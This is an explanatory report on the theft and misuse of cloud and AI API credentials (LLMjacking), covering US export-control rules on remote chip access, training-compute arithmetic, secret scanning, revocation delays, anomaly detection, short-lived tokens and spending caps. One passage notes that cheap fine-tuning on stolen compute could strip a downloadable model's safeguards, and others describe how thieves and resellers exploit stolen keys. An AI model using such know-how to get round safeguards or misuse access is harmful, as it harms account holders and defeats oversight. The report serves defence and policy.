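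In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), that would have made American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. The rule defined a customer's "beneficial owner" as anyone who exercises substantial control over it or owns at least 25% of it, according to the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the proposal also covered foreign resellers and carried out a 2021 executive order on cyberattacks and part of Biden's executive order on AI.

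Commerce had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the second of those orders, and the rule's current status is unclear. Cloud companies had wanted lighter requirements. In its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the industry group i2Coalition asked that providers be allowed to rely on customers' own statements about their AI models when deciding what to report. Such a statement from the account holder would reveal nothing about a thief using the same account.

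Remote-access limits are newer. The Bureau concluded in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could therefore rent one in, say, Malaysia. In December 2025, senators sponsoring a bill to change this argued that the Bureau had no authority to require a licence for such use (Senator McCormick's office, 2025).

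The Bureau of Industry and Security acted before Congress did, with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. It controls chips rather than cloud services. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries. It does not cover commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

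The Remote Access Security Act would give the Bureau explicit authority over remote use. The House passed it in January 2026, but the Senate had not voted on it by the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). A separate bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026).

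### Why nobody can steal a frontier training run unnoticed

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is about 40% of the advertised maximum for Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. A run of 10^26 operations then takes:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

The table shows what runs of different sizes would need. The last column assumes an illustrative rent of $3 per chip per hour, not any provider's quoted price.

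| Operations | Chip-days | Chips needed for a 100-day run | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2.9 million | 29,000 | $208 million |
| 10^25 | 290,000 | 2,900 | $21 million |
| 10^24 | 29,000 | 290 | $2.1 million |
| 10^22 | 290 | 3 | $21,000 |

No victim would overlook 29,000 chips running for 100 days. Few customers could rent that many, and a cloud company would normally negotiate such a deal with people it knew. A thief couldn't easily combine a few hundred chips from each of a hundred victims, because chips in a large training run constantly exchange results over a fast network. Any victim who noticed and cancelled the credential would also interrupt the run.

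The largest published bills for stolen model access are about $1 million. At $3 per chip-hour, $1 million would pay for about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, or half a percent of 10^26. A run of 10^22 operations is much easier to steal because it would take only 29 chips for ten days. It would cost the victim $21,000, which a company with a large cloud budget might not question until the bill arrived.

A company that wants to train a large model has also had better options than theft. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites reports that China could remotely use the equivalent of 670,000 H100s. At the rate above, that many chips would perform 10^26 operations in a little over four days. Much of this rental was lawful before November. If the new rule closes that route, a Chinese developer might turn to front companies, which can sign and keep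 paying for a long contract in a way that someone using a stolen account cannot.

The November rule also has a threshold, based on the capacity a data centre supplies rather than the size of a training run. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million units of total processing performance, added up across data centres that operate as one. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. They could finish a training run of 10^22 operations in about nine hours but would need more than ten years for one of 10^26. The thief with 29 chips would be using about 4% of the threshold capacity.

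### Stolen accounts that rent chips

Intruders rent machines on other people's cloud accounts, and the best-known purpose is mining cryptocurrency. In 2023, Microsoft described intruders who took over customers' cloud accounts to do this and ran up more than $300,000 in computing fees at targeted organisations. In a larger case, a Nebraska man pleaded guilty to wire fraud after obtaining $3.5 million of computing from two cloud companies in 2021 without paying. He had opened the accounts under false pretences rather than stealing credentials.

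At $3 per chip-hour, $300,000 would pay for about 1.4 × 10^23 operations and $3.5 million for about 1.7 × 10^24. The machines in these cases were older and often slower at AI work, so the actual totals would have been lower. Either sum would still pay for a 10^22-operation training run many times over, but the larger is less than 2% of the cost of a 10^26-operation run.

Cases of cryptocurrency mining overstate what a thief could do with AI chips, because miners can use many small, unconnected machines and lose little when one stops. Cloud companies also commonly limit how many advanced chips an account can rent until the customer asks for more. An intruder with administrative control might make that request in the victim's name, but the request gives the cloud company a chance to notice the intrusion.

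In one of the cases Google reported, attackers ran a model by linking a cloud project to a victim's billing account. Attackers could also use this method to rent chips. The victim pays for whatever runs in such a project, but an administrator who checks only the company's own projects won't find it.

### Jobs small enough to steal

Fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model, takes far less computing power than building one. A common approximation is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token of training text. To fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, someone would need:

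6 × (70 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^6) = 4.2 × 10^19 operations

That is about 1.2 chip-days, or less than $100 at the assumed rent, although the model would have to be spread over several chips. Someone could weaken the safeguards of a downloadable model with a job of this size. They could easily afford it, so the main benefit of a stolen account would be that the cloud company's records named someone else. The job would fall below any threshold high enough to spare ordinary customers, even if the person running it had rented the chips honestly.

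A thief who uses stolen credentials for inference, the running of a finished model, can stay out of chip records because they never rent a chip. A government's list of large chip customers would correctly show Anthropic or Amazon but not the person sending prompts.

This matters more as models do more with extra computing power at the time of use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run AI agents with larger computing budgets than standard tests allow. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that higher limits change both the agents' measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. AISI's results from March 2026 suggested that modest limits understate models' cybersecurity abilities. A thief with a large stolen quota could therefore get more out of the same model than a customer on a small budget, without training anything.

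Distillation involves both inference and training. The customer collects a model's answers through inference, then uses them in a training run that may be quite small. Anthropic attributed one such campaign to operators affiliated with Alibaba, and Uren puts it at 28.8 million exchanges. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, training a 70-billion-parameter model on all of them once would take about 2.4 × 10^22 operations, or 700 chip-days, which is about one four-thousandth of 10^26 operations.

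The accounts in that campaign were fraudulent, not stolen, but the calculation would be the same for stolen accounts. Whoever does the distilling would still need a capable model to start from, which someone must have trained with much more compute. A compute threshold could cover that original training run but miss the later one that added the copied skills.

### When the records name the victim

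The 2024 proposal covered foreign customers. When a foreigner steals an American company's credential, the cloud company's records show an American customer, so the extra check on foreigners never takes place. Theft can therefore put a foreign user outside the scheme, whereas a foreigner who opens an account under a false name must at least get through the check.

The November rule has a similar weakness because it depends on what exporters and data centres know about their customers. It requires them to investigate direct and indirect ownership by people in the restricted countries. A thorough, accurate investigation of a theft victim could still miss the person using its chips. US export law treats deliberate blindness as knowledge, so a data centre that ignored obvious signs of misuse could still be liable. The House's version of the Remote Access Security Act would also cover negligence,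 according to Freshfields.

A report under the proposed Cloud Security Act could likewise name the victim, but the victim might also learn of the theft from it. Investigators could then compare the chips used with the victim company's own projects, which is easier than telling apart the prompts of two users who both write code.

The share of chips listed under the wrong name matters as much as the number of wrong names. Suppose a register covers 1,000 cloud customers, of whom 999 each use ten chips and one uses 29,000. If thieves controlled 50 of the small accounts, 5% of the names would be misleading, but those accounts would hold only about 1.3% of the chips. Regulators could still use the register to find frontier training runs, but it would be much less useful for finding a person who had fine-tuned a model for cyberattacks.

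### If frontier models need less compute

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said in December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. A threshold of 10^26 could therefore miss models it was meant to catch. This does less to weaken the claim that nobody can steal enough compute for a frontier training run unnoticed, because even a run of 10^25 operations would take 2,900 chips for 100 days and leave a bill of about $21 million.

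The two problems become connected if governments lower their thresholds to keep up. Egan and Heim wanted an adjustable threshold for this sort of reason. But a run of 10^24 operations would cost about $2.1 million, only about twice the largest published bills for stolen model access. A threshold that low would cover runs that a determined thief might partly complete before anyone stopped them, as well as many more legitimate customers.

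Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a fifth each year. Training a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations today would then take 8 × 10^23 operations in three years, costing about $1.7 million, and 3.2 × 10^22 in five years, costing about $67,000. The five-year cost is well within the range of known thefts. Faster chips and lower rental prices would bring the cost into that range sooner.

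To train a model with stolen computing power, a thief would still need the improved algorithms, suitable training data and people who know how to run the training. Leading companies keep many of their methods secret. By the time those methods were public, someone would probably have released a downloadable model of similar ability, so stealing enough computing power to train another would make little sense. A thief would more plausibly use a stolen account to modify the downloadable model or run many copies of it.

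The strongest models of the day should stay out of a thief's reach for longer, because the leading companies can combine better algorithms with more chips. The calculation is reassuring about who is training at the frontier, but not for long about any fixed level of capability.

### Whether to identify model users as well

Some of these gaps would shrink if governments extended customer identification from people who rent chips to people who use hosted models. The nearest current debate, over the scope of the Remote Access Security Act, concerns export controls, but a provider would have to identify its users to enforce such controls on model access.

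IAPS distinguishes three kinds of cloud service the Act could cover. The Senate bill covers only the rental of basic computing infrastructure. IAPS wants to add managed platforms, on which a customer can train or run a model without managing the machines, because a company could otherwise avoid the law by switching products. The House version also appears to cover finished software that people use over the internet, which would include hosted models such as Claude.

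The main argument for identifying users of hosted models, as well as people who rent chips, is that hosted models give users capability without any chip rental to record. If the aim is to keep a dangerous cyber capability from certain people, it makes little sense to identify someone who rents 1,000 chips for weather forecasting but not someone who uses a frontier model to attack a power company.

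Clear legislation might also limit the government. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, its letter relied on powers over military and intelligence uses. The letter referred to sending or taking the models out of the United States, and IAPS says it was unclear whether this included remote use. The Biden administration had created an export category for some model weights, but the November rule abolished it. IAPS suggests that Congress could use the Act to define what the Bureau may and may not control, so that officials don't have to apply powers written for other purposes.

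IAPS warns that a broad law could give the executive branch sweeping power over ordinary software services. Compliance could also be costly. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) says the bill could significantly disrupt cloud companies, which have built their procedures on nearly twenty years of not treating cloud computing as an export.

Chip-based identification is attractive partly because a high threshold exempts most customers. Hosted models have no equivalent natural threshold, since a few hundred well-chosen prompts might be enough to help an attacker, while a company might send a million requests to sort its email. A rule based on volume would miss the attacker, and a rule covering every user would require collecting identity documents from a vast number of students, programmers and office workers.

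Theft further weakens the case for extending identity checks from chip rental to model access in general, because a thief with a copied API key passes as a customer who has already been checked. A chip rental provider that has been deceived about a customer's name can still notice the size of the job. A careful thief's requests to a model may look much like anyone else's, so the model provider has to rely more on the identity record, which is also easier to get around. Identification makes most sense for the few models whose misuse could do serious harm, where it is practical for providers to check how each customer connects as well as who it is.

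## Finding and revoking stolen credentials

A stolen credential stops working once the provider revokes it. If a key appears in public code, GitHub can find it and tell the company that issued it, which then revokes it without the customer doing anything. The customer then has to put a new key into its software. But if a thief copied the key from an infected computer or a private gateway, GitHub may have nothing to find.

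### How GitHub finds keys

Many API keys have a recognisable format. Anthropic's administrator keys, for example, begin with "sk-ant-admin". GitHub's scanner searches code for formats like this, and GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists 532 of them. The scanner runs free on all public repositories, while companies generally pay to use it on private ones.

When the scanner finds a key, it can alert the people who run the repository. If the repository is public and the key's issuer has joined GitHub's partner programme, GitHub also reports the key to the issuer. A feature called push protection blocks developers from uploading code that contains a recognised key. Developers can override the block, and it covers only the newest versions of each key format because older ones cause more false alarms.

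GitHub has gradually added AI companies' keys to its secret scanning. It began detecting keys for DeepSeek, Mistral, Cohere and Gemini in the two months before October 2025, according to its *Secret Protection expands default pattern support* (2025). Many of the DeepSeek keys that GitGuardian counted in 2025 had probably leaked by then. Push protection began blocking Mistral keys by default only in August 2026, according to GitHub's *Secret scanning coverage updates* (2026).

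GitHub can test whether some leaked keys still work, including those for xAI and OpenRouter. It can also alert a company to keys that its employees publish outside its own repositories. *Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring* (GitHub, 2026) explains that GitHub links these leaks to the company through the employee's account or work email address.

### Which providers revoke without asking

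GitHub lets the issuer of a reported key decide whether to revoke it or just notify the customer. Anthropic joined GitHub's programme in August 2024 and, according to its *API Key Best Practices*, automatically deactivates reported keys and emails the affected users. OpenAI immediately disables any key it detects on the public internet or inside an app in an app store. This may be why Fishbein found no working OpenAI keys among the hundreds of AI keys in files on VirusTotal.

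Since June 2024, Google Cloud has by default disabled exposed service account keys, which let a program log in to Google Cloud under its own identity (Liu and Martucci, 2024, *Automatically disabling leaked service account keys*). Google says its newer type of key for the Gemini API comes with "fast-acting leaked key enforcement", but doesn't specify a response time.

The table combines the providers' policies with GitHub's list. For companies other than Anthropic and AWS, the middle column comes from a late-2025 Chinese-language copy of that list, *关于 secret scanning 模式* ("About secret scanning patterns"), so some of them may have joined since.

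| Credential | Does GitHub report it to the issuer? | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API key | Yes | Anthropic disables it and emails the user |
| OpenAI API key | Yes | OpenAI disables it |
| Google Cloud service account key | Yes | Google disables it unless the customer has opted out |
| Gemini-specific key | No, though it reports Google's general API keys | Google stops newer keys that its own systems find |
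| AWS access key | Yes | AWS restricts what the key can do |
| xAI, Groq, OpenRouter or Hugging Face key | Yes | The issuer decides |
| DeepSeek, Mistral or Perplexity key | No | The owner has to act, unless the issuer finds the key itself |

Someone who finds a stranger's key usually can't cancel it. GitGuardian's software can deactivate a leaked Claude key, but only if the customer has given it an administrator key for the same organisation (GitGuardian's *Claude API Key*). Anyone else who finds a key has to contact the issuer. Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys* describes a public-interest project that looks for keys on websites. AWS takes reports by email, and Microsoft takes them through a web portal.

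The security company Cyble found OpenAI keys on about 3,000 live websites and in more than 5,000 public GitHub repositories (*When AI Secrets Go Public*). Some of those keys may already have stopped working, since OpenAI disables leaked keys it detects.

### What AWS's quarantine stops

When AWS finds an exposed access key, it attaches a set of restrictions, called a quarantine policy, to the user the key belongs to. According to AWS, the policy blocks certain actions to limit unauthorised charges and is meant to avoid affecting what the customer is already running. AWS also opens a support case with instructions for the customer.

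The quarantine now blocks some use of hosted models. Clark (2024) reported in *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy* that AWS extended the policy in response to attacks that security researchers had seen. The additions included five actions on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models. According to Sysdig, LLMjackers had used all five. AWS dates the edit to October 2, 2024, about five months after Sysdig published the first LLMjacking case. Until then, a thief with a quarantined key could apparently still use those actions.

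A quarantined key still works for anything that the policy doesn't block and the user has permission to do. Truffle Security found that 88% of the leaked AWS credentials it tested still worked, but some of them may have been in quarantine, in which case they could pass a login test but might be unable to run a model. The 88% may therefore overstate how many could be used for LLMjacking.

Bedrock also has its own API keys. AWS's *Handle compromised long-term and short-term Amazon Bedrock API keys* explains how to delete a key or stop a user from making calls with it.

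### How long cancellation takes

Anthropic says GitHub notifies it of an exposed key "immediately", but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a measured time from exposure to revocation. The published measurements cover only the time from when someone deletes a key to when it stops working.

*Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) reports the most detailed test. Leon created and deleted ten Google API keys, and after each deletion sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The keys kept working for 8 to 23 minutes, because the deletion reached some of Google's servers later than others. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another.

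Other credentials stopped working much sooner. The last column of the table shows how much a thief could spend in that time at $100,000 a day, the rate Google reported in some thefts.

| Credential | Time it worked after deletion | Possible charges |
|---|---|---|
| AWS access key | About 4 seconds | $5 |
| Google service account key | About 5 seconds | $6 |
| Newer Gemini key | About 1 minute | $69 |
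| Older Google API key, median | About 16 minutes | $1,100 |
| Older Google API key, longest | Nearly 23 minutes | $1,600 |

Google first told Leon that it wouldn't fix the delay, then reopened the report in May 2026 as a top-priority bug. The problem should matter less for Gemini as Google phases out the older keys there.

In the experiments with deliberately leaked keys, someone typically tried a key about two to 17 minutes after it became public. A provider that learned of a leak within a minute and cancelled the key within seconds would block most of these attempts. A thief with one of the older Google keys would often have had several minutes of access even if the owner had deleted the key at once.

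A slow cancellation still costs little compared with an unnoticed theft. METR's attacker used the stolen key for three weeks, or about 30,000 minutes. Short delays matter more when the thief wants something other than model time. Leon notes that a thief can download the owner's files with a deleted Gemini key until the key stops working. Another researcher found that four seconds was long enough to create new credentials with a deleted AWS key.

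### Replacing the key and keeping the service running

Anthropic recommends that customers who suspect a leak revoke the key immediately. Google instead tells them to create a new key, update their software and disable the old key only when the new one works. This avoids downtime, but the thief can keep using the old key until the customer has finished, which can take a while if the key is in several programs.

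Automatic revocation takes the decision to disable a key away from the customer, and it can break a running service without warning. Google therefore lets Cloud customers choose a setting called WAIT_FOR_ABUSE for their service account keys. Under this setting, Google notifies the customer of a leak but leaves the key active, although it may still disable the key if someone uses it in a way that harms Google Cloud.

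Suppose a shop's AI assistant stops working when the provider revokes its key. The shop loses $2,000 an hour and takes three hours to install a new key, so the interruption costs $6,000. If the alternative is an $82,000 theft like the one in Mexico, revocation is worth it when the chance of such a theft is above:

$6,000 ÷ $82,000 ≈ 7%

The chance may well be higher than that for a key in public code, since somebody is likely to try it within minutes, though not every attempt leads to a large theft. The answer could be different for a hospital that depends on the service, or for a key with a low spending limit. The calculation also covers only harm to the customer. A provider that wants to stop hackers from using its models has a reason to revoke a leaked key even if the customer would rather wait.

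There is little public evidence of how often revocation breaks a service. In one forum post, *Account blocked from generating standard API keys (AIza...) after leaked key incident*, a developer said Google's response to a leak had blocked an app on the day its test users were due to start. The developer had already deleted the leaked key and complained that every new key came in a different format. The complaint was probably at least partly a misunderstanding, because Google now issues all new Gemini keys in that format. The developer also couldn't create new projects, which the new format doesn't explain.

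### Thefts that scanning can't see

A scanner can find a key only in the places it searches. In the OpenAI forum post *Russian hackers stole my API key before app release*, a developer describes discovering the theft of a key through a $100 charge. The account's logs contained Russian and Chinese text and many requests for images. The developer found no sign of the key in the code's full history, which was private anyway.

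The largest gap in finding stolen credentials is those taken by infostealers. GitHub can recognise Anthropic's session tokens and report them to Anthropic, but a thief who has taken tokens from an infected computer has no reason to put them in a public repository. According to Okta, some organisations watch infostealer dumps and lock an employee's account or reset the password when the employee's credentials appear in one. This can work for dumps shared for free, but a log that a criminal sells to a single buyer is much harder to find.

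Code scanners also miss keys stolen from exposed gateways, because the thief can take them straight from a running program. If the thief sends requests through the gateway instead of copying its keys, the requests reach the provider from the customer's usual address. A company can pay to scan its own private repositories, but GitHub reports keys to issuers only when it finds them in public ones. OpenAI warns that a data breach can expose keys in private repositories too.

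Scanning therefore works best against accidental leaks of ordinary keys and is probably least effective for keys to restricted models, which are less likely to be in public code.

### Detecting unusual use

If nobody finds the stolen credential itself, the provider or the customer has to notice that someone is misusing it. Anomaly detection does this by comparing current activity with a baseline, usually the account's own history.

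The baseline is easiest to set at a company that doesn't use language models, because it is zero. Sugue reports that Google and Mandiant advise companies to treat any unauthorised activation of a language model service as a critical security incident. This would catch intruders who switch on models at such a company, without requiring any statistics about normal use.

Other customers need an alert threshold based on their normal spending, which for the Mexican team was about $6 a day. An alert at ten times that amount would have gone off about two minutes into the theft, if charges built up evenly and usage data arrived without delay. A company that spends $100,000 a day would need a threshold much closer to its normal spending, which would cause more false alarms.

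Some alerts use a fixed spending threshold instead of past behaviour. OpenAI suggests setting them at 90% and 95% of a monthly budget. Suppose a customer has a monthly budget of $10,000 and normally spends $300 a day. If a thief adds $200 a day from the first of the month, the 90% alert arrives on day 18, by which time the thief has spent $3,600.

These OpenAI alerts, like Google's billing alerts, notify the customer but don't block the traffic, so someone has to read the message and act. Truffle Security heard from owners of stolen Gemini keys who had no warning until the charges arrived, including a small business in Canada with a $10,000 bill.

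In September 2026, Okta reported that some AI providers detect this kind of abuse, automatically log affected users out and remove their payment cards. Okta doesn't name the providers or say what triggers the response. Logging everyone out of an account should stop a thief who is using a stolen session token, and removing the card limits further charges. But neither step necessarily cancels an API key or coding-tool token that the thief created while logged in.

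Users can also end their sessions themselves, though OpenAI says logging out of every device may take up to 30 minutes. Turning on a second login step, such as a code from a phone, doesn't remove anyone who is already logged in, so OpenAI tells victims to reset their password first.

Okta sells a product that rechecks a session if the user's network address or device changes. An administrator can then end that user's sessions across several services. Criminals can avoid such checks with anti-detect browsers, which can load a victim's session data and send the traffic through a proxy in a plausible location. This defeats "impossible travel" alerts, which look for two logins too far apart for one person to have traveled between them in the time available. Okta gives no figures for how many thefts its product catches or how often it interrupts a real user.

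### Sharing reports and closing resellers

A relay may hold keys from several companies, and each company can cancel only its own, so whoever discovers the relay has to tell all of them, as Team Cymru did with the servers it found. Companies can also share warnings automatically. Okta's product accepts them from other security tools through a standard called the Shared Signals Framework. If one tool finds malware on an employee's computer, Okta can treat that person's sessions as risky before anyone uses a stolen token.

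Reporting resellers has had mixed results. Before publishing its research on Poison Claude, Okta notified Anthropic and Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites. Okta also told AWS and Google that resellers appeared to be abusing their startup credit. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of Poison Claude's website, but as of July 16, 2026, it had declined to act against claudeopus.shop, a second domain that used its services.

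The second domain probably mattered more to existing customers, because Poison Claude had used it for the API their programs contacted. The warning would put off people visiting the website but might not interrupt anyone who had already set up Claude Code to use the service. Okta doesn't give Cloudflare's reason for refusing. A network company may find it hard to tell an unauthorised relay from a lawful gateway, since both can run the same software.

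Courts can force a reseller's website to close, but the process is slow. The seizure of Storm-2139's website became public more than five months after Microsoft first noticed the misuse. The stolen credentials also keep working after the website closes, and the operator can move to a new domain. Revoking the credentials cuts off the supply until the operator finds more.

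## Making a stolen credential worth less, and who bears the loss

Revoking a stolen credential works only after somebody has noticed the theft. Providers and customers can also limit in advance what a stolen credential can do, by making it expire, tying it to a network or device, or restricting which models it can use and how much it can spend. These limits work even if nobody discovers the theft, but customers have to turn most of them on, and those who haven't are usually billed for the thief's usage.

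### Tokens that expire

A stolen permanent API key works until somebody revokes it, while a stolen short-lived token stops working when it expires. Programs can get short-lived tokens through OAuth, a standard way of granting limited access, or through workload identity federation, in which a program uses an identity it already has.

Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes the second method. Suppose a company runs its program on Google Cloud. Google Cloud gives the program a signed statement of its identity, which the program sends to Anthropic. Anthropic checks the signature and compares the details with a rule written by the company's administrator. If they match, Anthropic returns a token that lasts an hour by default, although the administrator can choose any period from one minute to 24 hours. The token can't last longer than twice the time left on the signed statement,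 with a minimum of one minute. A thief who stole a statement with five minutes left could get a token that lasts ten minutes at most.

OpenAI introduced its version on May 26, 2026, according to its *Changelog*. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* explains that the program must present its outside identity again for each new token. Many other systems issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for requesting new tokens. Okta warns that malware can steal refresh tokens too, which would let a thief keep renewing access.

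Federation makes credentials expire sooner but does not reduce what they can do. Anthropic gives federated tokens the same access to its API as ordinary keys. A careless federation rule can also give a token to the wrong program. OpenAI lets administrators write a rule that accepts every code repository in an organisation, so an attacker who got malicious code into any of them might obtain a token meant for a different repository.

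Companies that switch from API keys to federation can leave an old key behind. Anthropic's software checks for an API key before it tries federation, so it silently uses the forgotten key, which also still works for anyone who has copied it.

Anthropic has a separate method for apps on iPhones and Macs. It checks that the app is genuine and issues a one-hour token, so the developer doesn't need to build a key into the app. This doesn't help with Android apps, where Fishbein found most of the exposed AI keys.

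### Tying a credential to a network or device

OpenAI tells users of GPT-6 Cyber to set up a network allowlist, or list of permitted addresses, and offers the feature to all API customers. Anthropic began testing a similar feature on November 5, 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*.

An IP allowlist would defeat most thieves who find a key in public code. It suits a company whose servers have fixed addresses better than a developer who works from home and cafés. A customer who allows a cloud company's whole address range also lets in any thief who rents a machine there. OpenAI's *IP allowlist* explains that the list doesn't cover logins to OpenAI's developer website and that a project's own list replaces the organisation's, so a loose project list can undo a strict organisation-wide one.

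With the method in OpenAI's *Mutual TLS*, a program has to present a certificate and prove that it holds the matching private key, as well as send its usual API key or token. Someone who copied only the API key can't do this, but malware on the server may be able to copy the private key too. OpenAI doesn't check whether the issuer has revoked a certificate, so after a theft the customer has to change which certificates OpenAI accepts.

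Okta recommends a related method called Demonstrating Proof-of-Possession. The program creates a pair of cryptographic keys, and the server ties the token to that pair. The program signs a short statement with the private key for each request. A copied token is useless without the private key, so the protection depends on how hard that key is to copy. OpenAI doesn't use this method for its certificate-based federation, and its tokens aren't tied to a particular certificate, so a thief could use a stolen token with any certificate that the victim's project accepts.

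Device-bound session credentials apply the same idea to web logins. The browser keeps a private key on the computer, ideally in a security chip, and the website regularly asks for proof that the browser still has it. A session token copied by an infostealer would soon stop working elsewhere. Chrome 145 for Windows, released in March 2026, can support this, but each website also has to adopt it, and Okta says it is still at an early stage. Caution is sensible because infostealer developers quickly found ways around an earlier defence, the encryption of sensitive data that Google began adding to Chrome in 2024.

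### Spending caps and alerts

Unlike a spending alert, a hard cap blocks further requests. A setting's name doesn't always show which one it is, and OpenAI has changed what its own setting does. When OpenAI launched project caps, it said it would reject requests above the limit (Willison, 2024). According to a later description quoted in the forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a monthly budget "does not enforce a hard cap on spending". OpenAI brought hard limits back on July 22, 2026. Customers have to turn on enforcement, and spending can slightly exceed the limit before enforcement takes effect (OpenAI, *Spend limits*).

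Anthropic caps most customers automatically. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists monthly caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three standard tiers, while its largest customers have none. It also limits how many tokens a customer can use per minute. At $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, a thief who used the whole standard quota for Claude Opus 5.5 would spend:

| Tier | Most a thief could spend per minute | Time to reach an unused monthly cap |
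|---|---|---|
| Start | $16 | 31 minutes |
| Build | $40 | 25 minutes |
| Scale | $80 | Nearly 42 hours |

The last row comes to about $115,000 a day, close to the worst daily losses Google has reported. A thief could spend faster by using several models at once, because most have separate quotas. The default caps therefore help small customers, but a thief could still run up very large charges on a larger customer's account.

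Google also caps spending on its Gemini API by tier. Tech Dev Notes (2026) reproduces Google's monthly limits from June: $250 for new paying customers, $2,000 for the next tier, and $20,000 to more than $100,000 for the top tier. Customers can qualify for the top tier once they have paid $1,000 in total and 30 days have passed since their first payment. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* says the company moves customers up automatically. A team like the one in Mexico, which normally paid $180 a month, would pass $1,000 in its sixth month. Its cap could then be at least $20,000, about 110 times its usual bill.

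Customers can set lower caps themselves. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* reports that these take about ten minutes to work and that users must pay Google for anything spent in the meantime. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes similar caps for Google's business AI platform, each covering one service in one project. In the October case, attackers linked their own projects to victims' billing accounts, so a cap on a victim's existing project would not have covered the new ones.

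Companies can also limit which models a key may use. A shop whose chatbot runs on a small, cheap model doesn't need a key that can reach a frontier model. Sugue reports that Google and Mandiant recommend restricting keys by model and setting a separate quota for each. For access control, the model restriction may matter more than a spending cap, because it limits what a thief can do even with the first request.

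### One theft with three kinds of credential

Suppose a thief spends $100,000 a day, or about $4,200 an hour. If the stolen credential is a permanent key with no cap, the thief can keep spending at that rate until the key is revoked. If it is a token that lasts an hour, a thief who copies it at a random moment can use it for half an hour on average and spend about $2,100. If it is a permanent key with a monthly cap of $10,000, of which the victim has already used $3,000, the thief can spend the remaining $7,000, plus about $700 in the ten minutes the cap takes to work, for a total of about $7,700.

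| Time before somebody stops the theft | Permanent key | One-hour token, on average | Capped key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $4,200 | $2,100 | $4,200 |
| 8 hours | $33,000 | $2,100 | $7,700 |
| 3 days | $300,000 | $2,100 | $7,700 |
| 3 weeks | $2.1 million | $2,100 | $7,700 |

The thief can use the capped key again when the next month starts. The victim's own programs also stop when the thief reaches the cap, which is one reason customers hesitate to set one.

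The order changes for a thief who sends only a hundred requests a day, at a cost of about $35. Over three weeks, the loss is $735 with either the permanent key or the capped key, because the thief never comes near the cap. With the one-hour token, the loss is less than a dollar. Caps do little against someone who wants a frontier model for a few hundred carefully chosen requests, while short-lived tokens limit that person as much as they limit a reseller.

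### What each provider offers

The entries below for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google follow each company's current documentation. Those for AWS and Azure mostly describe long-standing features. The exception is a cap on a single run of an AI agent, which Torii's *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* attributes to AWS.

| Provider | On by default | Customers can turn on | Only some customers get |
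|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Monthly usage limit, by tier | Hard caps, alerts, federation, certificates, API allowlist, limits by model | Allowlist for ChatGPT (Enterprise and Edu); federation for Codex (beta, on request) |
| Anthropic | Monthly cap for standard tiers | Lower caps, expiry dates for keys, federation, API allowlist (beta) | Allowlist for Claude's apps (Enterprise) |
| Google | Monthly cap on the Gemini API, by tier | Caps and alerts for each project | Higher caps, after more payments |
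| AWS | Quotas by model | Temporary credentials, network restrictions, budget alerts, cap on one agent run | Higher quotas, on request |
| Azure | Quotas by model | Managed identities instead of keys, network restrictions, budget alerts | Higher quotas, on request |

Small API customers can now use most of these protections. The main exceptions affect people who log in to an app instead of using the API. According to Anthropic's *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting*, IP allowlisting is available only on Enterprise plans, so a freelancer whose Claude session leaks has no equivalent protection.

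Each cap also covers only one provider. Torii points out that Google does not know what the same team spends on Claude. A gateway that holds keys for three providers, each with a $10,000 cap, could still cost its owner $30,000 in a month.

### What thieves can still do

Malware on a victim's machine can request new tokens just as the infected program does. It can also send requests through the victim's own browser, which defeats device-bound sessions, or from an approved address, which defeats an allowlist. But the thief then has to keep control of the machine instead of copying a secret once. In the METR theft, the server was open for several days, but the attacker used the stolen key for three weeks. With one-hour tokens, the attacker would probably have lost access soon after METR closed the server. Short-lived tokens are also much harder to sell, because a relay would need a constant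 supply of new ones.

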